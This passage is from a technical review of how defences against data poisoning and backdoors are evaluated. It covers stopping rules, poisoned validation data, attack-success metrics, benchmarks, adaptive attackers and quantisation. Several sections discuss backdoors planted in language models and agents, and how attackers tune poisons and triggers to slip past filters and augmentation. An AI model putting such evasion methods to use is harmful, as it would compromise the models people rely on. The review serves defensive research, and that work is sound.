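In *Low-Loss Subspace Compression*, Datta and Shadbolt again stopped the standard training runs at about 30 epochs, but trained their own subspace defence for 5,000. With three attackers, the defence also trains three networks in parallel, for a total of about 500 times as many network-epochs as one baseline network. The paper reports a better trade-off for this defence than for the baselines, but part of the gap could be due to the extra training.

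They plot the defence's accuracy throughout training and report that stopping at epoch 1,000 would have given the same mean accuracy on triggered images but more variation between attackers. The last 4,000 epochs therefore didn't raise the mean, but even 1,000 epochs is over 30 times as long as the baselines were trained. Extending the baselines to 1,000 epochs, or reporting the subspace defence after 30, would help separate the method's effect from that of training time.

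Even the figure of 30 epochs is uncertain. This paper reports the same stopping point and the same validation accuracy, 92% to 93%, as the earlier paper, although its main network has 15,722 parameters and the earlier paper's network had about 11 million. The description may have been carried over without being updated.

### When the validation data contain poison

After the attackers have contributed to the joint pool, both 2022 papers set aside 20% of it for validation. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt leave the attackers' labels on the poisoned images, so learning the backdoors improves a network's validation score.

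Suppose 11% of the pool is poisoned, as in their comparison of defences with 100 attackers. Two networks both classify 92% of clean images correctly. One has learned every backdoor, and the other ignores all the triggers. If the attackers chose labels at random, about a tenth of the poisoned labels are correct by chance. The validation scores would be roughly:

- backdoored network: 0.89 × 92% + 0.11 × 100% = 92.9%
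- network that ignores triggers: 0.89 × 92% + 0.11 × 10% = 83.0%

The backdoored network scores almost ten points higher. A defender who trained until this score stopped improving would give the backdoors time to form. Using the score to choose between defences could also lead the defender to reject the best one.

Validation loss can be even more misleading. If a safe network assigns a probability of 0.1% to the attacker's label on a poisoned image, its loss on that image is 6.9. Such images would add about 0.7 to the average loss. This part of the loss would grow as a defence made the network more confident in the true labels, which might trigger the stopping rule too soon.

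The problem grows with the amount of poison. One attacker with 66 poisons would contribute about 13 of 12,000 validation images, which could change accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. For *Low-Loss Subspace Compression*, the stated settings imply that 36% of the pool was poisoned, so the gap between the two networks could exceed 30 points.

If the defender filters the pool before setting aside validation data, the stopping signal will be cleaner than for the other defences. If the defender filters afterwards, a model will still score higher on the validation set if it learns the backdoor that the filter is meant to prevent. The simplest solution is to take the validation images from the defender's own contribution before applying any defence, and to use the same images throughout.

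### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers often save checkpoints of a network during training and then choose one to report. They should not choose the one with the lowest ASR. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they couldn't measure the ASR to make the same choice. The lowest measured ASR also tends to fall below the true value by chance. If ten independent checkpoints all had a true ASR of 20%, measured with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest measurement would average about 12%.

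The same applies to choosing a setting that controls a defence's timing. Li and colleagues tried switching from flagging to unlearning at epochs 10, 20, 30 and 40, and found that 20 worked best overall. A defender couldn't have made this comparison, though it probably did little to inflate ABL's results, because all four choices worked against the attacks.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy is legitimate when the aim is to test an attack. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) study poisons that cover a whole dataset to make it useless for training. One strong attack was seven times less effective if training stopped at epoch 8. They recommend judging these attacks by the highest test accuracy the network reaches at any point, since a defender might stop there. For a backdoor defence, the equivalent strict test would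 be the highest ASR among checkpoints a defender might reasonably choose, such as those within half a point of the best validation accuracy.

A curve of attack success against validation error gives more information than any single checkpoint. It lets readers compare defences at the same accuracy, instead of comparing a strong setting of one with a weak setting of another. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia et al.) plots such curves for an adaptive gradient matching attack, varying the amount of noise to produce the DP-SGD curve while keeping training fixed at 40 epochs. Researchers could also draw this kind of curve by measuring both quantities after each epoch.

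*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* tested both stopping after two epochs and training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate. Early stopping gave an attack success rate of 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while the longer training gave 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0 points. Early stopping would therefore be better on both axes of the graph.

Such a graph would also show whether a defence does better than training for less time. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an undefended network trained for 40 epochs had 92.5% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded 25% of the time. EPIC reached the same accuracy after 200 epochs, with an attack success rate of 2.3%. Spectral signatures reached 93.0% accuracy, with an attack success rate of 10%. Both filters therefore protected better than the shorter run, but EPIC took 110 minutes and spectral signatures more than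 three hours, compared with 15 minutes for the shorter run.

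## Which measurements show that one defence is better than another?

A graph of attack success against clean accuracy still leaves out what a network does with a triggered image when it doesn't give the attacker's label. If the attacker wanted "bird", a network that answers "frog" to every triggered picture has an ASR of 0%, but it misreads every such picture that isn't a frog. Robust accuracy exposes the problem, so a comparison needs three measurements:

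| Measurement | Test images | Answer that counts | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | With the trigger | The attacker's target label | Low |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | The true label | High |
| Robust accuracy | With the trigger | The true label | High |

As Liu and colleagues noted when they proposed NAB, many earlier papers tried only to lower the ASR on triggered images.

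If the test leaves out images that already belong to the target class, ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the shortfall is the share of images given some other wrong label. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, and they attribute the difference to the number of classes. Ordinary mistakes must explain part of the difference, because their standard network classified only 57.8% of clean Tiny ImageNet images correctly, so even a perfect defence would leave a shortfall of about 42 points. The fair upper limit for robust accuracy is the accuracy of a network trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered images.

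### A low ASR from a broken network

In *Low-Loss Subspace Compression*, Datta and Shadbolt measured ASR and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each attacker's random trigger covered about 40% of the pixels.

| Defence | ASR, 2 attackers | Robust accuracy, 2 attackers | ASR, 10 attackers | Robust accuracy, 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 12.8% | 4.65% | 10.1% | 44.0% |
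| Adversarial training with triggers | 10.0% | 37.5% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.0% | 9.25% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Activation clustering | 10.7% | 43.0% | 9.1% | 44.8% |
| Deep ensembles | 50.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Subspace defence | 5.1% | 48.5% | 10.1% | 62.9% |

Spectral signatures had the best ASR in the table against two attackers, at exactly 0.0%. But its robust accuracy, the share of triggered images given their true label, was about 10%, which is what random guessing would give with ten classes. Activation clustering reached 43%. Random guessing would also have produced the attackers' labels about 10% of the time, so the ASR of 0.0% suggests that the network gave triggered images a fixed label that neither attacker had chosen.

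Deep ensembles, which combine several independently trained networks, probably also failed by giving every input the same answer, but this answer was one attacker's target. That would produce an ASR of 100% for that attacker and 0% for the rest, which matches the averages of 50% with two attackers, 20% with five and 10% with ten. The standard deviations across attackers (50, 40 and 30 points) also match. On this explanation, ASR fell because one success was averaged over more attackers, not because the defence improved.

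The subspace defence, the extension of agent indexing described earlier, trains one network per attacker and keeps the networks' weights close together. The defender then either averages their weights into a single network or samples many weighted mixtures and combines their answers.

Datta and Shadbolt's defence had the highest robust accuracy in every column of the results table, but it was trained for far longer than the other defences. They also tried starting the networks from different random weights. With ten attackers, this lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 0.67%, but it also lowered robust accuracy from 62.9% to 14.9%, so judging by attack success rate alone would have favoured the worse version.

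Some of the paper's figures are doubtful. CutMix's robust accuracy of 4.65% may be a misprint for 46.5%, since it was 52.6% with five attackers. In another test, the trigger supposedly replaced every pixel, which would leave nothing of the original picture to recognise. Yet the paper reports robust accuracies of 46.1% for the subspace defence and 32.2% for activation clustering. The paper also doesn't report each defence's clean accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the network trained after spectral filtering still worked on ordinary pictures.

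### The chance floor

With ten attackers, four of the defences in the table have an ASR within 0.1 points of 10%, but their robust accuracies range from 8.5% to 62.9%. On a ten-class dataset, a network that guesses will have an ASR of 10%, and so will a perfect network if the test includes images from the target class. If the target class is "bird" and the test adds the trigger to images from all ten classes, a tenth of those images already show birds, and the correct answer "bird" counts as a successful attack.

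Ordinary mistakes don't change this floor much. Suppose a clean network has accuracy a on K equally common classes and spreads its mistakes evenly. The share of images it assigns to the target class is

a/K + (1 − a)/K = 1/K.

The first term is target-class images that it gets right, and the second is images from other classes that it gets wrong.

One way to correct for the attack success rate (ASR) that a network would have even without a backdoor is to exclude the target class from the test. This lowers that baseline to (1 − a)/(K − 1), where a is the network's accuracy and K is the number of classes, or about 0.9% for a network with 92% accuracy on ten classes. The other way is to train a network without poison, measure its ASR on the same triggered images, and subtract it.

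The two corrections give slightly different numbers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 triggered images are birds, and that a network classifies all of them and 180 of the other 900 as birds. The raw ASR is 28%. Subtracting a floor of 10% leaves 18%, while excluding the birds gives 180/900, or 20%. Dividing the 18% by 0.9, the fraction of images that aren't birds, also gives 20%. Papers should report which correction they used.

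The floor is still worth measuring after excluding the target class, because networks don't spread their mistakes evenly. It can differ between pairs of classes, as it did for Tran and colleagues. The problem nearly disappears on datasets with many classes. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-100 with no poison, the average ASR was never above 0.8%.

### Catching poisons and stopping the attack

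A filter's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Augmentation defences don't flag examples, so researchers can compare them with filters only by using results measured after training.

A filter with high recall can still fail to prevent a backdoor, as SPECTRE's failure against the striped images showed. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and a filter catches 95% of them. It leaves 250, which were enough for a working backdoor in Tran and colleagues' experiments. If only 500 images had been poisoned, the same recall would have left 25. The number of poisons needed also depends on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model that never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. A filter that left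 250 would have prevented that backdoor.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports both kinds of measurement for a filter that needs neither trusted data nor a guess at the number of poisons. The attacker had poisoned 10% of each dataset:

| Attack and dataset | Poisons caught | Clean images flagged | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
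| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 15.6% | 100% | 0.5% | 88.4% | 81.4% |
| BadNets, 200 classes of ImageNet | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.1% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Blended pattern, Tiny ImageNet | 97.9% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 32.4% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Blended pattern, 200 classes of ImageNet | 93.5% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 62.0% | 62.6% |

In the last row, the backdoor survived almost intact even though the filter had the lowest false positive rate and a recall that would be described as excellent in many papers. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, was 0.98, which would have made it look even better. On CIFAR-10 the filter removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by seven points, probably because it discarded about 7,000 clean images.

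*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* counts a detector as successful if its recall is above 80%, and a defence as successful only if the ASR falls below 20%. A method can meet either criterion without meeting the other. For example, the spectral filter missed nearly a quarter of the poisons in one version of the airplane attack but still stopped it.

Controls can show why a filter failed. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, filtered collections of captioned images. (This is not the team behind Anti-Backdoor Learning.) Against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons the text, their filter caught 91.3% of the poisons, but the attack's success rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. They then repeated the training with different examples removed:

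| Examples removed | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Everything the filter flagged | 91.7% |
| Only the poisons it flagged | 79.0% |
| All the poisons | 1.6% |

The missed poisons were enough to keep the attack working. The false positives may have helped the attack, since discarding clean examples raises the poisons' share of the remaining data. However, each figure comes from a single training run.

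Some papers skip retraining and compare the number of poisoned examples left after filtering with a number known to be enough for an attack. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) estimates that the most sensitive of several detectors would miss 372 of 1,242 poisoned examples in one dataset, when 225 had been enough for a noticeable attack. This is a reasonable way to show that a filter is inadequate, but it is less reliable for showing that one is safe, because the missed examples are not a random sample and could be the weakest poisons or the most effective ones.

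### Variation between attackers and between training runs

The figure after a ± sign can measure different things. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression* trains with a single random seed and reports the standard deviation across attackers. Activation clustering's robust accuracy of 43.0 ± 0.0 with two attackers therefore means only that the network did equally well on both attackers' images. Another training run might have given 35% or 50% for both.

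In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, the ± figures come from three independent runs. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps images, the ASR after filtering and retraining on CIFAR-10 was 32.9 ± 46.6. One run at about 99% and two at zero would give these numbers. The filter's recall, 87.9% with a standard deviation of 17.0 points, also fits one run at about 64% and two at 100%. If so, the defence removed the backdoor in two runs and failed in the third, and no run had an ASR near 33%. For results like these, the number of runs in which the backdoor survived is more informative than the mean.

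Three runs are also too few to find occasional failures. If a defence fails in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will show no failure, and a 35% chance that ten runs will show none. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half.

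Part of this variation comes from the attack. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images to poison affects the ASR, especially at low poison rates. Each run should therefore use a new random set of poisons, and every defence should face the same sets. Comparing two defences run by run then removes the variation they share.

With several attackers, a fair report shows how results vary both between attackers and between training runs. For each run, researchers can record the mean attack success rate (ASR) and the ASR of the most successful attacker, then give the average and spread of both across runs. A large gap between the two within a run means that some attackers succeeded much more often than others, while a large spread across runs means that the defence is unreliable.

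### Running the defence with no attack

The control run with no poison matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by one point when the training data is poisoned and by five points when it is clean. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, the average loss is 4.96 points, but a paper that tested only poisoned datasets would report a loss of one point.

Accuracy after filtering a poisoned pool is a poor measure of the harm done by a filter's false positives, because removing poisons can itself change how well a model does its ordinary task. Li and colleagues tested this with Shadowcast, an attack that makes a model mistake one concept for another. When they removed only the poisons that their filter had detected and kept every clean example, performance on the clean task fell from 90.2% to 69.7%, a loss that false positives could not have caused. In other cases,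 removing poisons improves clean performance, which can hide the damage from false positives.

A run without poison avoids this confusion, because every example that a filter removes is then a mistake, and any change in clean accuracy beyond normal variation between runs is caused by the defence. Li and colleagues' filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed one. Adding the trigger to test images in the same run also gives the defended network's chance floor, which may differ from an ordinary network's if the defence has changed which mistakes the network makes.

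### Single combined scores

Three measurements can rank defences in three different orders, so some researchers combine them. Wu and colleagues use two scores, both between 0 and 1. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

The robust improvement rate (RIR) replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

RIR = [max(0, rise in robust accuracy) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

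They can pick different winners. Suppose that an undefended network has an ASR of 95%, a clean accuracy of 93% and a robust accuracy of 5%, and that three imaginary defences give these results:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 91% | 45% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| B | 8% | 92% | 86% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| C | 21% | 93% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

A wins on DER even though it misclassifies more than half of the triggered images. B wins on RIR.

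DER also gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few users would agree with. If a point of clean accuracy were worth w points of ASR, A would still win for w below 7, B would win between 7 and 13, and C would win above 13. Someone running a photo-sorting service that nobody is likely to attack might reasonably choose a high w, but the maker of a system that reads road signs might not.

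A defence that does nothing gets a DER of 0.5, and so does one that raises the ASR without lowering clean accuracy, because the formula ignores increases in ASR. If the undefended ASR is only 10%, which can happen when there are many attackers, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.55. An average DER over many attacks therefore depends mostly on the strong ones.

Combined scores are still useful for catching extreme trade-offs. Against one attack in Li and colleagues' tests, their filter lowered the attack's success by 96.1 points and a rival defence lowered it by 96.6. But the rival lowered clean performance by 92.4 points, compared with 1.2 for the filter. The rival's DER was therefore 0.52, barely better than doing nothing, while the filter's was 0.97.

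When results are closer, researchers can set limits before the tests instead of choosing a weight. They could, for instance, allow a loss of at most one point of clean accuracy, and then compare ASR and robust accuracy among the defences that meet that limit. In the imaginary example, this limit would exclude A, and B would beat C on both remaining measurements.

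## Do rankings hold across attacks, datasets and tuning effort?

Rankings of defences often change with the attack, dataset or poison rate. One reason is that attacks vary widely in strength. If an attack fails even without a defence, good and bad defences get the same score.

### How the set-up affects the attacks

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of two targeted poisoning attacks (feature collision and convex polytope) and two backdoor attacks, all of which leave the labels unchanged. They ran each test 100 times with random images and classes, then changed one condition at a time. They also built a standard benchmark with the same limits for every attack and added two newer attacks to it.

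| Attack | Original test, recreated | Benchmark, last layer only, CIFAR-10 | Benchmark, last layer only, Tiny ImageNet | Benchmark, full training, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 49% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 3% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 100% | 2.3% |
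| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |

Different changes to the test setup weakened different attacks. Random crops and flips, which most developers use anyway, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. The success rate of the hidden-trigger attack fell from 69% to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, which is more widely used than the network in its original test. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the chosen test image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. Three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network was a different type from the attacker's. Limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range weakened all four.

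Even the order of the attacks is unstable. Convex polytope beats feature collision on CIFAR-10 and loses to it on Tiny ImageNet.

Both backdoor attacks almost never worked in the benchmark's full training runs. Borgnia and colleagues measured attack success rates of 65% and 60% for undefended networks under the same two types of attack, and CutMix clearly beat the filters there. Under the benchmark's conditions, CutMix and the filters would have tied. Crops and flips are also mild augmentation, so if the undefended network trains without them, an augmentation defence may get credit for protection that ordinary training would have provided.

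Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied dataset size while keeping the poison rate at 1%, and found no consistent trend in attack success. The poison rate alone therefore doesn't describe an attack's strength, so papers should also give the number of poisons. Small samples make comparisons less reliable too. The original hidden-trigger paper reported ten CIFAR-10 trials, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for an attack that works half the time.

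### BackdoorBench: one protocol, 11,492 pairs

Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022 and expanded it in 2024 from 8 attacks and 9 defences to 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main evaluation combines 12 attacks and 16 defences with four datasets, four types of network and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10% of the whole pool. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

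With filters such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, the attack success rate (ASR) mostly rose with the poison rate. Wu and colleagues attribute this to filters probably missing more poisons when there are more to catch. With defences that fine-tune the finished network on clean images, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply as the poison rate increased. In one example, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly when 5% of the pool was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was. The network trained with 10% poison had more left to learn from those images, so fine-tuning probably changed it more and disturbed the backdoor.

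Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags the examples a network learns fastest, also worked better when more of the data was poisoned. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images it flagged were poisoned when the poison rate was 5%, but all 500 were when the rate was 10%. A filter could therefore beat another filter or an augmentation defence at one poison rate and lose to it at another.

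Results also depend on the attack and dataset. Most defences easily removed BadNets, but many struggled with the blended attack, which is just as old. For most defences, the combined score (DER) was much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

BackdoorBench has too little augmentation to show whether filtering or augmentation works better. Its 32 defences include several filters, but not mixup, CutMix or adversarial training against poisons. The closest to augmentation is NAB, which combines a detector with a defensive trigger.

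Shared benchmarks can also spread errors. *TARE*, which tests defences on unpoisoned twins, finds that some networks in a public collection of backdoored models were under-trained. Fine-tuning these networks partly completes their training, so a defence that does this can appear to improve clean accuracy. In the published results, accuracy rose in 13 of 15 cases with under-trained networks and in none of 25 with properly trained ones. Thirteen papers had reused the networks and reproduced the effect without noting it. One attributed a 3.4-point gain against WaNet to its defence. In the *TARE* experiments, the same defence raised the accuracy of a never-poisoned twin by 2.4 points, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the twin was trained on a better schedule.

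### What 183 papers tested

*SoK*, by Abad and colleagues, surveys 183 papers on backdoor defences published at leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

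About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). About 5% reported run time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, although some of the defences only detect backdoors and so don't produce a new network to measure.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments to find out how much these habits matter. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four types of network and five attacks. The defences they tested included three filters (spectral signatures, incompatibility clustering and Meta-Sift) and one augmentation defence, PDB, which trains a second backdoor to override the attacker's.

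### The filters and PDB on larger datasets

These are the average results on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. Poison rates are relative to the whole pool.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% (53.6%) | 63.5% (57.9%) | 79.6% (55.0%) | 95.3% (46.5%) |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 55.9% (69.2%) | 65.7% (68.5%) | 80.0% (66.7%) | 95.1% (63.9%) |
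| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 8.3% (12.6%) | 22.7% (12.3%) | 47.5% (12.2%) | 68.3% (9.1%) |
| PDB | 71.6% | 34.3% (64.6%) | 36.7% (64.8%) | 22.0% (62.2%) | 20.7% (60.5%) |

PDB looks like the clear winner and also did well on MNIST, but the test was very hard on filters. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images. If a dirty-label attacker poisons 1% of the pool and gives every poison the same label, the target class contains 500 poisons and about 495 clean images. At 20%, it contains 10,000 poisons and about 400 clean images. Meta-Sift and spectral signatures both need poisons to be a minority of each class. Four of the five attacks change the labels, so most of the results in the table come from conditions these filters weren't designed for.

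The rise from 41% to 95% under spectral signatures probably reflects the attacks more than the filter. Abad and colleagues report the undefended ASR only as an average over poison rates. That average was about 98% for BadNets but only 59% for the blended attack and 43% for WaNet, which suggests that those two often failed when there were few poisoned samples. Across all five attacks, the average ASR was roughly 74% without a defence and 70% after spectral filtering, so the filter may have made little difference at any poison rate.

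PDB's apparent improvement between poisoning rates of 1% and 5% may also be an artefact. Narcissus, a clean-label attack that many of the defences failed to stop, can't poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, so the average at higher rates excludes it.

The results without an attack also favour PDB. It lowered clean accuracy by roughly 8 points from the undefended average of about 80%, compared with about 11 points for the other two filters and 67 for Meta-Sift. These averages may hide some damage. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points out that overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model can still do what it could before a repair. A network that stops recognising one class but improves slightly on the others can have the same average as before.

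The order reversed on ImageNet-1K. Meta-Sift kept the ASR between 0.1% and 1.4%, with clean accuracy of about 71%. Spectral signatures left an ASR of at least 83%, with accuracy of 14% to 16%. PDB and incompatibility clustering didn't finish within the ten-hour limit.

Meta-Sift's two results, 12% on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K, are hard to reconcile. It can reliably extract about 5% of a dataset, which would be 25 images per class on CIFAR-100. A network trained on so few might well reach only 12%. On ImageNet-1K, 5% is about 64 photographs per class, far too few to train a network to 71% from scratch. A likely explanation is that the ImageNet networks started from pre-trained weights. They would then have been accurate already, and brief further training on a small subset would have been unlikely to plant a backdoor. If so, Meta-Sift's success is due more to the pre-training than to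 the filter.

PDB's failure to finish reflects its speed. In its designers' tests, PDB took about twice as long as ordinary training, which can easily exceed ten hours on a dataset of this size. A defender who can wait a week might still choose it. Comparisons should report run times on clean data as well as poisoned data, because Abad and colleagues found that some defences take longer when there is no backdoor to find.

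### A score for consistency

Abad and colleagues propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS) to measure how much a defence's results vary between datasets. For a defence d and an experiment e, meaning one combination of settings, let μ(d,e) be the average ASR over all datasets. With E experiments and |D| datasets,

MADS(d) = [1 / (E × |D|)] × Σₑ Σᵢ |ASR(d,e,i) − μ(d,e)|,

where i runs over the datasets. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 40%, the three differences are 35, 20 and 55 points, and the score is their average, 36.7. Lower scores mean more consistent results.

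A useless defence that left an ASR of 95% on every dataset would get a perfect score of 0. A defence that destroyed the network's accuracy everywhere would also score 0, provided that the ASR was always the same. Three defences, Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, scored close to 0 in the experiments. The first two lost most of their clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB had no ImageNet result. Abad and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

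The score also depends on how consistent the attack is across datasets. Given the reported averages for undefended ResNet-18 networks, a defence that did nothing would score 8.4 against BadNets and 42.8 against AdvDoor, which adds an optimised pattern to the whole image. The second score is higher because AdvDoor succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-100 and hardly ever on the other two datasets. Calculating the score from the fall in ASR, and only for attacks that work on every dataset, would remove much of this effect. The score would still need to appear next to the average ASR and clean accuracy.

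Some rankings hold across many attacks. Li and colleagues compared their filter, TraceGuard, with three others on 19 poisoned datasets, mostly of captioned images. TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poisons on average, while the others caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. It had the highest or joint highest recall on 17 of the 19 datasets. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain so large a margin. But the ranking is by poisons caught, and in one of the team's own tests, described earlier, the attack still worked even though the filter caught over 90% of them.

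### Default settings or equal tuning?

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its official code. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Their guidelines also allow researchers to tune every defence with the same effort instead.

Default settings prevent experimenters from favouring a method by tuning it harder. They also reflect the position of a defender who has never seen the attack and so can't choose settings to suit it. Using defaults takes much less computing time too. The successful experiments took more than 170 days, and trying 20 settings for each would have taken over nine years.

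But defaults come from earlier tuning, often on CIFAR-10, so they favour defences developed on data similar to the test data. They also don't account for what the defender knows. Anyone moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 can see that each class has 500 images instead of 5,000, and could adjust a filter accordingly. Meta-Sift's 12% accuracy might have been much higher with a larger clean subset. A real defender wouldn't know the number of poisons, though, so it is fair to penalise a filter that fails because its default is set for too few.

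Equal tuning is hard to define. Twenty trial runs can test 20 values of a single setting, but only about two values each of four settings in combination. If the limit is computing time, a defence that takes twice as long to run gets half as many trials. Tuning also helps some methods more than others. Wu and colleagues found that settings had a very strong effect on defences that prune neurons, but little effect on Anti-Backdoor Learning or I-BAU.

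Researchers also shouldn't choose settings by their ASR on the test attack, for the same reason they shouldn't choose checkpoints that way. A better method is to plant practice backdoors in the pool, choose the settings that stop them while keeping clean accuracy acceptable, and then test on different attacks. Every defence would get the same practice attacks and the same computing budget.

Whether to compare defences at their default settings or after equal tuning depends on the claim. Default results show how a defence performs when someone downloads the code and runs it on new data. They are weak evidence that filtering is better than augmentation, or the reverse, because a good method can perform badly with poor defaults. For that claim, equal tuning is worth the extra work, even if it means testing fewer defences. Reporting the default results as well would show how much each method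 depends on tuning.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in these benchmarks stay the same whatever defence they face, but a real attacker can read the defence's paper, download its code and practise on a similar dataset.

Filters are vulnerable because they rely on poisons differing measurably from clean data. An attacker can test poisons on a filter of their own and adjust them until they pass, and may not need to know which filter the defender uses. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on machine-learning malware detectors that exploits their disagreements with antivirus software. The poisons are valid Windows programs that look normal in the detectors' feature space. Spectral signatures and five other defences reduced the attack's success in some cases, but none did so consistently.

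Augmentation is vulnerable because it relies on assumptions about the trigger. An attacker can spread the trigger over the whole image if the defender cuts out boxes, or use a logo if the defender trains on random coloured pixels. Randomness helps the defender because the attacker can't predict exactly how each image will change, but an attacker who knows the general procedure can prepare poisons that still work on average.

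Evasion usually involves a trade-off. A fainter trigger may need more poisons, and a trigger that survives augmentation may be easier to see. A fair test should therefore give the attacker the same number of poisons, knowledge and limits on visible changes against every defence. The attacker should also put equal effort into beating each one. If a team spends a month attacking a filter and an afternoon attacking CutMix, CutMix will look safer than it is. Effort may have varied just as widely across the 58% of papers that considered adaptive attackers.

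Evaluations should include both simple and adaptive attacks. Abad and colleagues found that a defence can fail against an attack that seems easy to stop. For example, incompatibility clustering left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Since an attacker can always choose the simple attack, the most relevant figure for each defence is its worst result across both kinds.

### Testing the model that people will use

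Developers often compress a finished network by quantisation, which stores its weights as small integers instead of 32-bit numbers. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences against a BadNets backdoor before and after compression, using one type of network and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. At full precision, the backdoor was detected in two of the ten combinations of defence and dataset. With 8-bit weights it was detected in none, although the ASR stayed above 99%.

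The result is narrower than it sounds, because both detections came from Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to a given class. The two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, had already failed at full precision, so compression can't have caused their failure. Pandey and Ye used standard settings for all five defences, and they accept that tuning might have helped. They also used the filters to judge whether a finished model had a backdoor, rather than to remove poisons before training.

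Even Neural Cleanse's failure may come from the software. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the pattern for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit network, every class had a size of exactly 27.9. Neural Cleanse searches using gradients, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools don't directly support gradients for quantised models. The identical values would be consistent with a search that made little or no progress.

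Filtering and augmentation run before compression by design, as Pandey and Ye recommend for defences. It is still worth measuring the ASR again after compression. With 4-bit weights, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while the ASR only fell to 91.0%. Some backdoors also stay dormant at full precision and become active after compression. According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), defences that work at full precision may become much less effective against them. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that testing the exact compressed model would have exposed the behaviour in all its experiments. Attackers usually create these backdoors by manipulating the model's weights or the compression software, so cleaning the training data would not prevent them.

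### Other triggers for the same backdoor

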